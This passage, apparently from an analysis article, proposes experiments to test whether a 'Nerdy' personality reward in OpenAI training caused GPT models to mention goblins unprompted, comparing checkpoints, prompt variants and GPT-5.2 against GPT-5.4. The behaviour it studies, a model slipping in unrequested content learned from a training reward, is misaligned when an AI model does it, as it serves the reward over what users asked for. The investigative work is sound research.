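- the Nerdy prompt given to a model from another developer
- fixed-text scoring of "goblin" at successive checkpoints
- paraphrases of the Nerdy prompt, or deletions of single sentences
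- a second training run that differs only in the Nerdy reward.

The last test would provide the strongest evidence that the reward caused the habit, but it is expensive. OpenAI removed the reward for later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the data. If goblins become rare in later models, their rarity won't show which change was responsible.

Outsiders can't inspect the reward or the intermediate checkpoints, but they could run part of the two-by-two design while OpenAI's API offers both models. They would send several thousand everyday requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with and without the published lines of the Nerdy prompt, and have annotators mark mentions of goblins that the request didn't call for. The missing passages of the prompt and any hidden API instructions would limit the comparison with ChatGPT, but the results would show whether the prompt already had a large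 effect on GPT-5.2. OpenAI's training figures suggest that it did, while its production figures seem to contradict this.
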